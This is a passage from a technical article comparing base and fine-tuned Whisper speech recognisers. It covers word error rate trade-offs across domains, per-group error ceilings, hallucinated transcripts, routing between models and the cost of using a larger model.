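The 0.95-point loss on noisy Turkish recordings could be spread evenly, with nearly one extra error per hundred words for everybody, or it could come from a 9.5-point loss on 10% of the speech and no change on the rest.

One protection is to set a maximum WER for every group and compare averages only among the models that meet it. Suppose a Turkish service allows no more than 12.5% on either media speech or noisy recordings. The base model passes, with 12.17% on media speech and 11.87% on noisy recordings. The specialised model fails because its WER on noisy recordings is 12.82%, so the service would choose the base model despite its higher average WER.

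A ceiling on each group's WER can also favour specialisation. In the aphasia study by Bao and colleagues, fine-tuning cut WER on aphasic speech from 75.5% to 45.4% without harming accuracy on TED talks. If it had instead raised WER on ordinary speech by half a point, and people with aphasia supplied 1% of a service's words, the gain would lower average WER by 0.30 points and the loss would raise it by 0.50. The unmodified model would then have the lower average WER, but a 50% ceiling would rule it out because its WER on aphasic speech is 75.5%.

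Both examples depend on how finely the developer divides the groups. A ceiling set for all "noisy recordings" can still leave the recogniser performing badly on one accent within that group.

### Invented text

A model can invent sentences without this being apparent from its average word error rate. When one person in the Leiden study answered "gaat wel" ("it's okay"), Whisper large-v2 transcribed this as the Dutch for "thank you cordially for watching and until next time". The specialised model also produced unrelated text, turning "good afternoon" into a phrase about something orange.

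In the breast cancer comparison, two systems with similar average error rates had very different worst cases. Whisper large-v3 averaged only three points worse than Amazon Transcribe Medical, but its three worst WERs were 303%, 244% and 205%, while Amazon's were all exactly 100%. A blank transcript would score 100%, whereas a WER of 303% requires at least two inserted words for every word spoken. Clinicians can see when a passage is missing, but they may not notice false text if it reads fluently.

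Both kinds of model can invent words, so this fault doesn't settle the choice between them in general. A developer can weight invented words more heavily in the formula or set a separate limit on them, such as a maximum number per hour of audio.

### When the outside share is unknown or changes

A team that has not launched its product can only guess at p. If it cares only about average WER, it needs only the expected value of p, because the reduction in WER from fine-tuning, g − p(g + l), is linear in p. With the loss measured on the Turkish grid, the fine-tuned model lowers WER by 0.87 points if 40% of the words come from outside the domain and raises it by 0.85 points if 70% do. A team that thinks these two cases are equally likely should expect almost no difference between the models. It might still prefer the base model, which would have a lower WER if p turned out to be high.

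After launch, the developer can estimate how much of the speech falls outside the domain by labelling a random sample of recordings as inside or outside and counting the words in each category. But users whose speech the recogniser transcribes badly may stop using it, so the sample may understate the demand for transcribing speech from outside the domain.

Small changes in use matter most when the threshold is low. If a doctor who dictates 2,000 words a day with MedASR starts using it for consultations too, 430 words of consultation a day, about three minutes of talking, would cancel MedASR's advantage over Whisper base.en by the all-words measure.

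### Routing between two models

A developer can keep both models and send each recording to the one that suits it. With equal shares of media speech and noisy recordings, a perfect router would give the Turkish service an average WER of 10.45%. Suppose instead that the router is wrong 10% of the time for both kinds:

media speech: 0.9 × 9.02 + 0.1 × 12.17 = 9.34%

noisy recordings: 0.9 × 11.87 + 0.1 × 12.82 = 11.97%

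average: 10.65%

When domain and outside speech have equal shares and the router is wrong 10% of the time, routing gives an average word error rate of about 10.65%, compared with 10.92% for the fine-tuned model alone and 12.02% for the base model alone. Both kinds of speech stay below the 12.5% ceiling. The improvement over the fine-tuned model is only 0.27 points, or about one error in 370 words. With equal shares, routing beats that model only if the router is wrong less than l / (g + l) of the time, where g is the fine-tuned model's gain on domain speech and l is its loss on outside speech. Here that limit is 23%. With a router that is wrong 10% of the time, routing has the lowest average error rate when outside speech makes up between 27% and 97% of the words.

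Routing helps more when the specialised model's losses are larger. If the outside speech resembled the FLEURS grid, the same router would lower the average from 11.26% with the fine-tuned model alone to 10.26%.

These figures assume that the router's mistakes are random. A real router may send the same person's speech to the wrong model every time, so its errors also need checking by speaker group. A developer who knows where each recording comes from can avoid most of these errors by routing according to the source instead of the sound. For example, a hospital could send audio from its dictation app to one model and audio from consulting rooms to another.

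Two copies of Whisper large-v3-turbo have about 1.62 billion weights in total, roughly as many as the full large-v3. If the developer keeps the LoRA matrices unmerged, both models can share one stored base, and the second adds only a few per cent to storage. Only one model runs on each recording, so the router is the only extra computation. Testing and updating two models and a router may be the larger continuing burden.

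Wüstenbecker and colleagues ran three recognisers on every clip, so they didn't need a router. One recogniser was tuned for air traffic control and two were general, and a language model merged their transcripts. The merged text had 37% fewer errors than the best single recogniser's output. Its WER was 10.2% for controllers and 18.3% for pilots. The team used this method to prepare training data, where speed matters less. A live service would have to run all four models on every recording.

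A prompt can provide part of the benefit without changing the model's weights, and the developer can omit it for other speech. Piaget gave unmodified Whisper models 15 example messages as context, which lowered their WERs by 13 to 18 percentage points. With the prompt, the medium-sized model still had a WER of about 30%, compared with 17.8% for the fine-tuned version. The prompted results also overstate how well a prompt would work in use, because the examples came from the test set.

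### Using a larger general model

Instead of specialising turbo, the Turkish service could switch to the full Whisper large-v3. The table compares the options, in per cent, for an equal mix of the two kinds of speech. The routed rows are calculated from the leaderboard's figures, assuming a router that is wrong 10% of the time.

| Option | Media speech | Noisy recordings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
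| Turbo (the base) | 12.17 | 11.87 | 12.02 |
| Large-v3 | 11.93 | 11.35 | 11.64 |
| Fine-tuned turbo | 9.02 | 12.82 | 10.92 |
| Turbo and fine-tuned turbo, routed | 9.34 | 11.97 | 10.65 |
| Large-v3 and fine-tuned turbo, routed | 9.31 | 11.50 | 10.40 |

Large-v3 beats turbo on both kinds of speech and needs no training data, but its average is 0.72 points worse than fine-tuned turbo's. Fine-tuned turbo is 2.91 points better than large-v3 on media speech and 1.47 points worse on noisy recordings, so it breaks even with large-v3 when 66% of the speech is noisy, compared with 77% for plain turbo. A service with 70% noisy speech would do better with fine-tuned turbo than with plain turbo, and best with large-v3.

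Large-v3 is also slower than turbo. On the same hardware, Srivastav and colleagues found that turbo transcribed 200 seconds of short English clips per second of computing, and large-v3 transcribed 146. For long recordings the figures were 148 and 68.6, so an hour of audio took turbo about 24 seconds and large-v3 about 52. Routing between the two turbo models would use about as much memory as large-v3 and keep most of turbo's speed. Pairing large-v3 with the fine-tuned model gives the lowest average in the table, but the two models have about 2.36 billion weights in total, and the noisy half of the audio would run at large-v3's speed.
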